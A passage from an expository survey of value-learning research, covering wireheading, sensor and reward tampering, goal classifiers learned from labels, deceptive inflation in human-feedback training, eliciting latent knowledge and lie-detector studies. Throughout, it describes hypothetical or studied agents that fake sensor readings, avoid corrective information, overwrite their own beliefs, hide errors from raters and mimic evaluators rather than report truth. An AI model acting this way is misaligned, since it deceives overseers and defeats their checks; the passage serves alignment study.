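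The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains why the formula uses the probabilities the agent will have later. A drone has to bring a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the person is reduces utility by 0.05. If the drone judges the future by its present probabilities, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever it learns, so finding out lowers its expected utility to 0.45. If it judges each future by the probabilities it will have then, finding out raises its expected utility to 0.95.

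An agent that relies on its current ratings may even prevent itself from learning, much as the agent in the grid world avoided the user who would have corrected it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that, for this reason, removes the part of itself that learns from training data.

The inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on h, so we can replace it with a single function U(h) = Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h). As *value learners and wireheading* points out, the agent therefore has one fixed utility function over histories, even though it seems to be changing its mind. But these histories contain only observations and actions. To give the agent an environmental goal, we have to make the candidates functions of world states, and the designer must then supply three things:

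- a type of state for the candidates to take as input
- a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate before any evidence arrives
- a rule linking observations to utility, which gives the probability of each observation if a certain candidate were correct and the world were in a certain state.

*Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) objects that Dewey's formula provides no criterion for judging whether a utility function is correct. The third item has to supply that criterion, but the agent can't check it as it would a weather forecast. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the rule from its data. If the designers assume that people always thank the robot for a good delivery, but some thank it out of politeness, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from their thanks.

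A badly chosen rule can also give the agent a reason to avoid evidence. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It already knows that if it asks, its programmers will say "cake", so asking would lead it to bake one cake, with utility 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its equal probabilities and causes three deaths, with expected utility 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

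Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, requires the average probability of each candidate after any action to equal its probability now. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must then already be certain that cake is right, so three deaths are worth nothing to it. Suppose, however, that the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. A reliable person is ready to tell it that the right option is the harder one. If it listens, it will make one of the right thing and score 1, but if it stays ignorant, it will make three of the easier thing and expect to score 1.5. The average probability of "cake" is 0.5 either way, so the condition doesn't stop the agent from avoiding the answer. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier.

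### Reward as evidence

The third item on Dewey's list could be a rule about rewards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models a person who sees the state s and sends the reward u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function, unknown to the agent. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, which may change the reward before it reaches the agent. If d_s is the change the sensors make in state s, the agent receives r = d_s(u\*(s)). It treats r as evidence and rules out every candidate u for which u(s) ≠ r.

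This rule alone doesn't help. Every candidate that survives gives the state s the utility r, so the expected utility of s is also r, and the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss:

| Candidate | Prior probability | Utility of neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
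| u₁ (the true function) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can lose and rig its sensor so that the reward reads 1. This evidence rules out u₁ and makes the program certain of u₂, under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, so the program prefers to lose. Its utility depends on the state of the board, but it has manufactured evidence for a goal that is easier to achieve.

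Everitt and Hutter add a constraint that compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates with u(s) = r. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state to which the action might lead. With the fixed sensor, B gives a reward of 1 probability 1, while C gives it probability 1/3, so the constraint forbids this plan. Losing with an honest sensor has expected utility 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program now prefers the neutral position. In general, the value of any permitted action becomes

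V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to s. The received reward no longer appears, so the agent has no incentive to falsify it. It can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes its probabilities for the candidates.

In a small simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate functions, the reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor showed the highest reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with accurate sensors.

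The proof covers one action followed by one reward and assumes that the person sees the state and reports its utility without error. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensors are honest. To make them agree, Everitt and Hutter suggest working out the prior from a few states in which the sensors are certainly honest. Two well-chosen states were enough in their simulation. They leave open what happens if no prior fits exactly.

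The constraint can also miss tampering that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If both chess candidates had prior probability 1/2, a sensor that swapped rewards of 1 and −1 would satisfy the constraint, even though it would convince the program of the wrong function after a loss. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* how an agent that acts more than once could exploit such a swap. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the other side's reward instead. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

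Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, uninfluenceable learning. The correct reward function must depend only on the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. One way is to have the agent estimate what people would have told it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so that it gains nothing by manipulating them. The agent may still seek information too eagerly, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate its user.

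Another difficulty is that a utility function over world states can still be a goal about sensors, since the state includes them. For example, one candidate might be "the reward signal reads 1". Everitt and Hutter note that no reward can count against this candidate, because it agrees with every signal, accurate or not. They suggest admitting only candidates that ignore, or nearly ignore, the condition of the sensors. Otherwise, one has to hope that the prior gives candidates like this one too little weight to matter.

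### Causal diagrams and belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to find out which parts of the world an agent might have a reason to influence. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. The agent can have an incentive to change a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. When the reward is a function of observations, there are two such paths:

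- action → task-relevant state → observation → reward
- action → condition of the sensors → observation → reward.

The designers want the agent to use the first path by delivering a sandwich, but it could use the second by putting up a picture. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

The proposal, taken from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief state, which is the summary of past observations and actions that the agent uses to make predictions. This could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Observations still affect beliefs, so the path through the sensors remains and the diagram alone doesn't rule out tampering. An additional arrow from the agent's actions to its beliefs protects the goal, because a robot that remembers putting up the picture can discount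 the image.

Everitt and colleagues return to the grid world in which an agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its view. The agent begins with a clear view and can remove the pictures later. To predict what it will see after removing them, it must track where the real diamonds are. Its belief state therefore contains the information needed to evaluate the reward function.

For the proposal to work, several conditions have to hold:

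- The observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has made progress on the task. If the agent could never remove the pictures or see past them, a model trained to predict observations would have no reason to represent the real diamonds.
- The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can score well by entering them.
- The predictive model must be private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
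- The reward function must stay fixed, and the agent must plan as if its present predictive model will also guide its later actions.

The last condition is necessary because a new model may encode the same belief differently. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would encourage the opposite behaviour after the switch, although nothing in the world has changed. As with changes to the reward function, an agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its old model, even if the new one is more accurate, unless it plans as if the current model will stay in use.

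### Corrupted beliefs

If utility depends on beliefs, changing the beliefs might seem as attractive as changing the camera image was. Suppose that the sandwich robot can write "sandwich in the room, probability 1" into its own memory while the room is empty. With the success rates from the previous section, its plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Utility it expects to compute afterwards | Utility of the states its present model predicts |
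|---|---|---|
| Deliver a sandwich | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Put a picture in front of the camera | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overwrite its memory | 10 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the first column overwrites its memory, while one that maximises the second delivers the sandwich, because its present model predicts that the room will still be empty even if it changes its memory. The utility function must therefore evaluate the states the agent now predicts rather than the beliefs it will later have about them.

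As the previous section explained, an agent that judges plans by its present utility function likewise avoids rewriting its scoring program. Hibbard proves that such an agent never replaces its utility function if it changes itself only when the result is strictly better. He assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. As he acknowledges, his framework also leaves out the agent's physical implementation, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent accidentally overwrites a memory chip or someone else changes it.

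Practical approximations can bring back the incentive to self-modify. *value learners and wireheading* considers an agent that looks only N steps ahead. At the next step it will look one step further into the future, and it may then make choices that are worse for the period it cares about now. It therefore has a reason to shorten its planning horizon to N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on.

### Wrong models and missing matches

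The agent can also have false beliefs without wanting them. Suppose the robot's model has a single state for "sandwich on the table" and "picture of a sandwich in front of the camera". The robot then calculates an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92 for putting up the picture, compared with 8.4 for delivering a sandwich, so it puts up the picture, believing this is what the designers wanted.

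A search over many plans makes such errors more likely to matter. If the model wrongly gives the highest possible utility to one plan in a thousand, a robot that considers 10 random plans has a 1% chance of finding one. A robot that considers 5,000 has a 99% chance, and it will then prefer that plan to any delivery that might fail.

One reply is to keep several models instead of only the most probable one. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.7 to the crude model and 0.3 to one that separates pictures from sandwiches. The picture plan is then worth 0.7 × 9.92 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 6.95, so the robot delivers the sandwich. It would choose the picture only if the crude model had a probability above about 0.85. Keeping several models helps only if one of them is accurate. The robot might also learn the difference between pictures and sandwiches if it kept exploring after training, as Hibbard recommends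 for many real settings.

Even with an accurate model, the designers' specification has to match the right part of it. In Hibbard's example with the unobserved variable r, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". This would match nothing if the model had no such variable, and would be ambiguous if there were two. Hibbard accepts that an agent without a match will fail, or will keep learning to try to find one. He expects matching to be manageable in the physical world, where designers know that people, buildings and businesses exist and can describe them with text, pictures and sounds. But he assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not provide one. Matching is harder when the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can read.

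Matching a specification to the wrong variable may be more dangerous than finding no match. The specification "the sandwich that the camera shows" could match the variable for the sandwich itself or the variable for the sandwich-shaped part of the image. In the second case, the robot again has a goal about its observations, even though it computes utility from its model. Learning the utility function from rewards, as Everitt and Hutter propose, removes the need to name the variable in advance, but both variables fit the rewards equally well as long as every sandwich image the robot has seen came from a real sandwich.

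## Learning the goal classifier from labelled examples

An agent that computes utility from its world model needs a function that picks out the right states of that model. Hibbard's designers described those states in words and relied on the agent to match the words to a variable. If nobody can write such a description, the designers can instead label examples as successes or failures and have the agent learn a goal classifier that fits the labels. However, many classifiers fit any given set of labels, and the agent can behave quite differently depending on which one it maximises.

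### Three ways to teach a system what a bridge is

*Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three designs for a system that has to learn bridge-building from examples:

| Design | Input to the classifier | If the system plays a bridge video to its own camera | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on observations | Sensor data | The video passes, unless the trainers labelled a similar trick as a failure | Trainers cannot foresee every trick |
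| Classifier on model states | States of a world model | The video fails, because the inferred state contains a screen and no bridge | The labels also fit a hypothesis about the labelling |
| Human judgement of hypotheses | States of a world model, including imaginary ones | The video fails for the same reason | People have to understand the system's model |

In the design with a classifier on model states, the system first learns a world model by training only on prediction, without any goal. It then infers the state behind each labelled example and learns a classifier on those states. Suppose it later finds a trick that no trainer showed it, such as hanging a painted backdrop across the river. It would infer a state with a backdrop and no bridge, so the classifier could reject the plan because the bridge is missing. A classifier on camera images could not tell the backdrop from a real bridge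 if the painting were good enough.

### A hypothesis about the labels

Consider two goal classifiers that the system might learn:

- g_bridge(s) = 1 if the situation s contains a properly built bridge.
- g_label(s) = 1 if s is one of the situations that people recorded for this system's training and labelled "bridge".

A good world model includes the labellers and the files where they store the results, so g_label is a function of model states, just as g_bridge is. g_label concerns only the labels people actually gave, not what they would say about other situations.

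g_label fits every label by construction. Suppose the trainers add the painted backdrop and label it "not a bridge". Then g_bridge gives 0, and g_label also gives 0 because people labelled it that way. To rule out g_label, the trainers would need an example labelled "bridge" that nobody had labelled "bridge", which is a contradiction. More negative examples can rule out screens, backdrops and scale models one by one, but none of them can rule out g_label.

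Mistakes by the trainers make g_label fit better than the intended classifier, g_bridge. Suppose they label 1,000 examples and get 20 wrong. If the learner assumes a 2% error rate, the labels have probability 0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴¹ under g_bridge and probability 1 under g_label. A learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, as Hibbard's agent does for its models, would give g_label more weight even if its description were 140 bits longer. Without mistakes, only the lengths matter. Whether g_bridge is shorter depends on how the system's model represents bridges and its own training files.

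If the trainers can still add examples, an agent that maximises g_label has a reason to get some situation into the record with the label "bridge", perhaps by editing the file. A commenter on the post imagines an agent that creates stimuli to hack the labeller's brain. If the trainers can no longer add examples, no future bridge satisfies g_label, and the agent has no reason to build one.

Another commenter asks whether this is just overfitting, as when a system that learned the piano in a green room infers that playing requires one. The cases differ because trainers can rule out the green-room hypothesis with one example of someone playing in a blue room, but no example of this kind rules out g_label.

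In the third design, people instead judge made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody is labelling anything. There g_bridge gives 1 and g_label gives 0, so the answer "bridge" counts against g_label. This works because the classifier receives only the imaginary state, which contains no labels. But people can judge a made-up state only if the system can explain it to them, and the post treats producing such explanations as a large unsolved problem.

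### Distance from a known success

Taylor and colleagues propose a method that needs only one example of success. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the system notes which model state it infers. Call this state s_G. The utility of any other state s is then its closeness to s_G:

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(s_G)‖.

Here φ reduces a model state, which may have millions of variables, to a short list of numbers called features, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two such lists. Everything depends on the choice of φ. Taylor and colleagues test the idea on three states:

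- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has fooled the camera with a picture, and has also fooled the scale and the person with the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged its sensors and connected a delusion box.

States A and B produce the same observations now, but they lead to different ones later. If the system moves the camera to the side, the sandwich in state A still looks like a sandwich, while the picture in state B turns out to be a sheet of paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that one can predict future observations well from φ(s), whatever the system does next. Suppose φ consists of two such predictions about the camera:

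| State | Probability of a sandwich image if nothing moves | Probability after the camera moves to the side | Distance from state A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, delusion box | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

If s_G has the same features as A, the real sandwich scores higher than the picture. However, the delusion box scores the same as the real sandwich, because the box can respond to every camera movement with the right image. Adding more predictions to φ doesn't help if the box simulates the sandwich well enough.

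Taylor and colleagues suggest also looking at earlier states. Just before state C, the system could have looked at the room and found no sandwich, so that earlier state has the features (0, 0). The features then jump by 1.41 in a single step when the system connects the box. If we require φ to change slowly, say by at most 0.3 per step, then φ(C) must stay within 0.3 of (0, 0). It is therefore at least 1.41 − 0.3 = 1.11 away from φ(A), and the box scores well below the sandwich.

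Taylor and colleagues present this as an idea that nobody has yet formalised, and the example shows two difficulties. The first is that a real sandwich also arrives in one step, so under the same limit a real delivery would at first score no better than the box. The features would have to drift towards φ(A) after a delivery and stay away from it after the system connects the box, although the observations are identical from then on. Only information about how the state came about can distinguish the two cases. The second difficulty is that the system might replace its sensors one at a time, so that each step is small.

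Using a single success state causes another problem, because that state contains much more than a sandwich. The person who brought the sandwich was in the room, and their presence may well be one of the features, since it helps to predict future observations. The system would then get its highest score by keeping someone in the room. Recording several success states in different circumstances would make this less likely.

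### Consulting a classifier and maximising it

An agent that maximises a classifier's score searches for the cases that score highest, so a classifier that is right about most cases supplied by others may not be good enough. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of other things, and then has to make a screwdriver. It might make an extremely tiny one, because that is cheap to make and the classifier accepts it. Nobody had thought to include a tiny screwdriver in the training set as a failure. One can add such cases with the correct labels, but people find strange objects hard to judge, and the neural networks of 2016 still made further errors of the same kind after this training.

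Classifiers that judge whether a robot has completed its task make many errors, even when people use them only to check results. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell which of 2,197 recorded attempts, drawn from 14 public sources, had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored highest, at 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model scored above 0.60.

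The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. This bias is more harmful than the opposite one for an agent that maximises the verdict, because the agent can seek out false successes. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797, so part of the problem lies in the visual input.

The five detectors trained specifically on robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of them, Guardian, scored 0.85 on a benchmark its own developers had released, the best of all 13 models, but averaged only 0.63 over all sources. It had apparently learned features of that benchmark that do not carry over to other robots and tasks.

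The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how a classifier can look accurate and still fail when training maximises its score. They measured how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. For the reward model Robometer, this figure was 0.850 before training, which looks good. Against the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. These made up only 17% of the failures. In the other 83% the robot achieved little, and Robometer ranked a success above them about 91% of the time:

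0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Averaging therefore hid the difficult failures among the easy ones. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether an attempt opened a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named.

They also devised a check to run before training. Someone labels a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, then compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training should make them more common. The prediction was right in all nine training studies where they tried it, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The check uses far fewer attempts than a training run, which takes 5,040. But it needs a separate category for each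 kind of failure, so it can't predict an increase in a kind that nobody has thought of. Training more gently was no substitute for the check, because it only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues want a system to learn a "conservative" concept of a screwdriver, which leaves out strange borderline cases. The simplest rule that fits the examples is too broad because it may accept a tiny screwdriver. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, and since the system can't copy any of them exactly, it would have to report that it can't make screwdrivers. A conservative concept lies between the two, and Taylor and colleagues are not sure that it has a natural definition.

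One approach is to train a second system, a critic, to distinguish the new objects from the examples, and to reward the first system for objects that the critic can't distinguish. But detecting a difference is often easier than avoiding one. If the first system doesn't have the exact shade of paint used on the example screwdrivers, the critic will always be able to tell them apart. Another approach is to compare objects only on a few important features, but the program that extracts those features may miss differences that matter.

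Researchers can raise the confidence required to count an attempt as a success. The robot-training project *VLAW* (2026) used a small vision-language model to judge videos of attempts. The model's direct yes-or-no answers labelled too many failed attempts as successes, so *VLAW* counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced the number of false successes.

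A stricter threshold can also reject real successes. *RoboReward* describes a robot that opened its drawer but received only 2 points out of 5, and notes that such errors weaken the signal from which the robot learns. A threshold helps only if false successes score lower than real ones. In one set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's recommended threshold of 0.6 accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures. Raising the threshold is unlikely to fix a classifier that tends to score failures above successes.

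### Learners that ask

A system could also ask a person about doubtful cases. Taylor and colleagues retell an old story they call a parable, about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness.

A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. It classifies a case only when all of these hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person for the label. For a picture of an American tank in bright sunshine, the hypotheses "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" would disagree, so the learner would ask, and the person's answer would rule out "bright picture". If the learner starts with N fixed hypotheses, one of which is correct, and people always answer correctly, each answer rules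 out at least one hypothesis. The learner therefore asks at most N − 1 questions and never misclassifies a case. A conservative concept could then be the set of cases that all the remaining hypotheses accept.

This guarantee fails for g_label. When the learner meets a new bridge, g_bridge gives 1 and g_label gives 0, because nobody has labelled the bridge yet. The learner asks, the person says "bridge", and g_label then gives 1 as well. Neither hypothesis is ruled out, and the same thing happens at the next bridge, so the learner would never misclassify a bridge but would have to ask about every one. The limit of N − 1 questions assumes that asking about a case doesn't change a hypothesis's output for that case, which is false for g_label.

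The guarantee also requires the correct hypothesis to be in the set, and *FailBench* illustrates the risk when it isn't. On 59 of its attempts, 11 of the 13 models were all wrong, and the other two answered "failure" almost regardless of the input. A robot that asked for help only when those 11 models disagreed would not have asked about any of the 59. Taylor and colleagues also knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple kinds of hypotheses. Extensions that don't require a correct hypothesis in the set can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features.

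### Labels from people who see only part of the state

Asking a person helps only if the person knows the answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the case where the AI system sees the whole state but the people who judge it see only observations. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares pairs of histories and a program infers a reward function from the choices. If the person sees the full states and tends to choose the history with the higher total reward, with random errors of a known form, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every history up to a constant, which is all one needs to find the best policy.

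A person who sees only observations o forms a belief B(s | o) about the history s that produced them, and judges the average value under that belief. If the program ignores this, it learns how good each history looks to the person. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software while the person reads only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides any error messages. A successful installation appears in the log with either command, but a hidden failure leaves the log empty, as skipping does.

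Suppose that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 3, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and skipping 0. When the log is empty, the person thinks that the assistant hid a failure with probability 0.2 and otherwise that it skipped the package, so an empty log looks worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. The three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | How good it looks to the person |
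|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 0 | 1.2 |

Training on this person's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: a policy looks better than the truly best one and leads the person to overestimate its results more than the best one would. With these numbers, the honest installation would look best to someone who suspects a hidden failure with probability above 2/3.

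More suspicion is not a general remedy, as Lang and colleagues' other example shows. Here a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the assistant can add a long report that the person would rather not read. Suppose that a quiet success is worth 3, a success with a report 2, any failure −1 and skipping 0, and that half the attempts succeed. The quiet installation is truly best, with a value of 1 against 0.5 for the version with a report. If the person believes that an empty log means success with probability p, the policies appear to be worth:

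- 3p for skipping the package, since the log is always empty
- 0.5 × 3p − 0.5 = 1.5p − 0.5 for the quiet installation
- 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the installation with a report.

The quiet installation looks worse than skipping for every value of p. The assistant learns to skip the package from a trusting person and to write reports from a very suspicious one. Lang and colleagues call the report-writing error overjustification, meaning that the policy makes the person underestimate its results less but achieves less true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

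If each state produces a fixed observation, and one policy looks optimal but isn't while another is optimal but doesn't look it, then the first policy provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

A better program would account for the person's limited view. If it had an exact model of what the person believes after each sequence of observations, the person's choices would determine the total reward of every history, up to a constant and any change to the reward function that averages out to zero under every belief the person could form.

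In the first example, the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose a person who sees this log considers the two cases equally likely. A success is really worth 3 in either case, but the person would make the same choices if it were worth 1 with the normal command and 5 with the hiding command, because the average is still 3. A program that learned these values would calculate an expected value of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1 for hiding errors and 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 for showing them. It would therefore hide errors, even though its model of the person was accurate.

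The second example has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person under four settings. The standard method never found the best policy, while the method that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three settings. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify than a simulated person's, but if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

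### Labels that mix means with ends

People who see the whole state can still give misleading labels, because they judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow. Someone who watches the sandwich robot pick up a sandwich may rate that state highly because a delivery usually comes next. A program that treats the rating as a judgement of the current state alone learns that holding a sandwich is good in itself.

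Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state with reward −1 and then to the goal state, which has a large reward M, before returning to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

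Let M = 20, and suppose an attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01 per step. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and brings 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the intermediate state brings −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1, because people know that it leads to the goal. Staying there appears to earn 1 per step, while the full cycle appears to earn (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step, so the agent stays there forever. It does so whenever the learned reward for that state is above about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

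The standard way of learning rewards can produce much larger errors. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single steps from the same state and take the expected future into account. If the program is designed as though they judge only the immediate reward, it learns each state's long-term value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. In the example, the intermediate state scores 18.6 more than the common state and the goal scores 19.8 more, so a state that is only a means to the goal is rated almost as highly as the goal itself.

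The result depends on the agent being unable to return to the goal often, and on it being able to remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. A sandwich robot whose orders are rare might meet both conditions, and would stand in the kitchen holding a sandwich. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed on the ladder indefinitely. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist learns to reward short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. It keeps arranging such periods without ever curing the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming. They prove severe failure only for the three-state example, and leave a general theorem for later work.

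### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may know things about a state that the people judging that state cannot see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a system to report this knowledge. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the model may "know" this even though the predicted images look fine. In the version in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and the question is whether the diamond will really stay there or only appear to.

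The obvious method is to add a component that answers questions and train it on cases where people can check the answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the difficulty using two terms from the original report. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents about the diamond, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Their answers agree in every case where people reach the right conclusion, so correct labels for those cases can't distinguish them. The human simulator resembles g_label, but because it reports what people would conclude, it also gives answers in new cases. When someone has tampered with the cameras, it answers that the diamond is safe.

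Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own beliefs. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and a system that gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator". They prove two results about systems that perform optimally in training:

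- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the system must be the evaluation simulator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the evaluation simulator.

If an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right, a system trained on these labels may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would classify code differently only when its faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

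The second theorem shows only that training may go wrong. It applies to methods that do not favour any system over others that perform equally well in training. A method based on examining the system's internal workings could favour honest systems, and so could a training process biased towards simpler systems, if honesty is simpler. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

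Researchers can examine a neural network's internal workings by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Probes also learn from labelled examples, so they have the same problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that when researchers fit a truth probe only on cases where the model follows its instructions, they can't tell whether the probe detects the truth or the answer the instructions prescribe. The probe can then fail in other cases, even though a different probe could still read the truth from the same activations.

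In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies by answering whether their last response was a lie. They induced lies in 12 settings, such as flattering a user or pretending to be bad at chess, and measured how often a detector gave a lie a higher score than a truthful answer. Training raised this rate from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, and more varied training data didn't help. Training on one kind of pretended inability carried over to pretended weakness at chess, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. The detectors seem to have learned surface features of the labelled lies.

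The labels were uncertain, and about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without special training when asked whether there had been a lie. This suggests that capable models already have much of the relevant knowledge, at least about lies induced by a prompt.

Lies are harder to detect in models trained to lie than in models prompted to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify from the models' written reasoning, so they knew when an answer contradicted a belief. For detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities, the paper reports a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on lies induced by a prompt and 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

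Models built to lie may not resemble models that became dishonest in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* therefore uses Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. They evidently know the facts, because they occasionally answer correctly.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes varying the quality of evaluations during training and telling the model how good each one is. After training, people would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extending the pattern as intended. For the vault, the model would have to infer from a series of improving but fallible inspections that an ideal inspection examines the diamond itself, not just footage from better cameras.

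## What happens to the goal when the world model changes

A goal classifier that takes model states as input works only while the agent keeps the same model. An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model, and the new one may have different states. The old utility function U has no values for these states, so the agent can't compare plans until it has some way to extend U to them. De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. (An agent's ontology is the collection of states and kinds of things that make up its model.)

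Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, the temperature depends on how the atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, and a goal defined as a function of their movements would then have no input. The people who built the agent still want it to control the temperature.

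### Maps between two models

De Blanc works with finite models like the POMDPs of the first section. He writes the transition probabilities for each action x as a matrix Tˣ and the observation probabilities as a matrix A. The states change, but the actions and sensors stay the same. He looks for a map φ that assigns to every new state s₁ a probability distribution over the old states s₀. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to:

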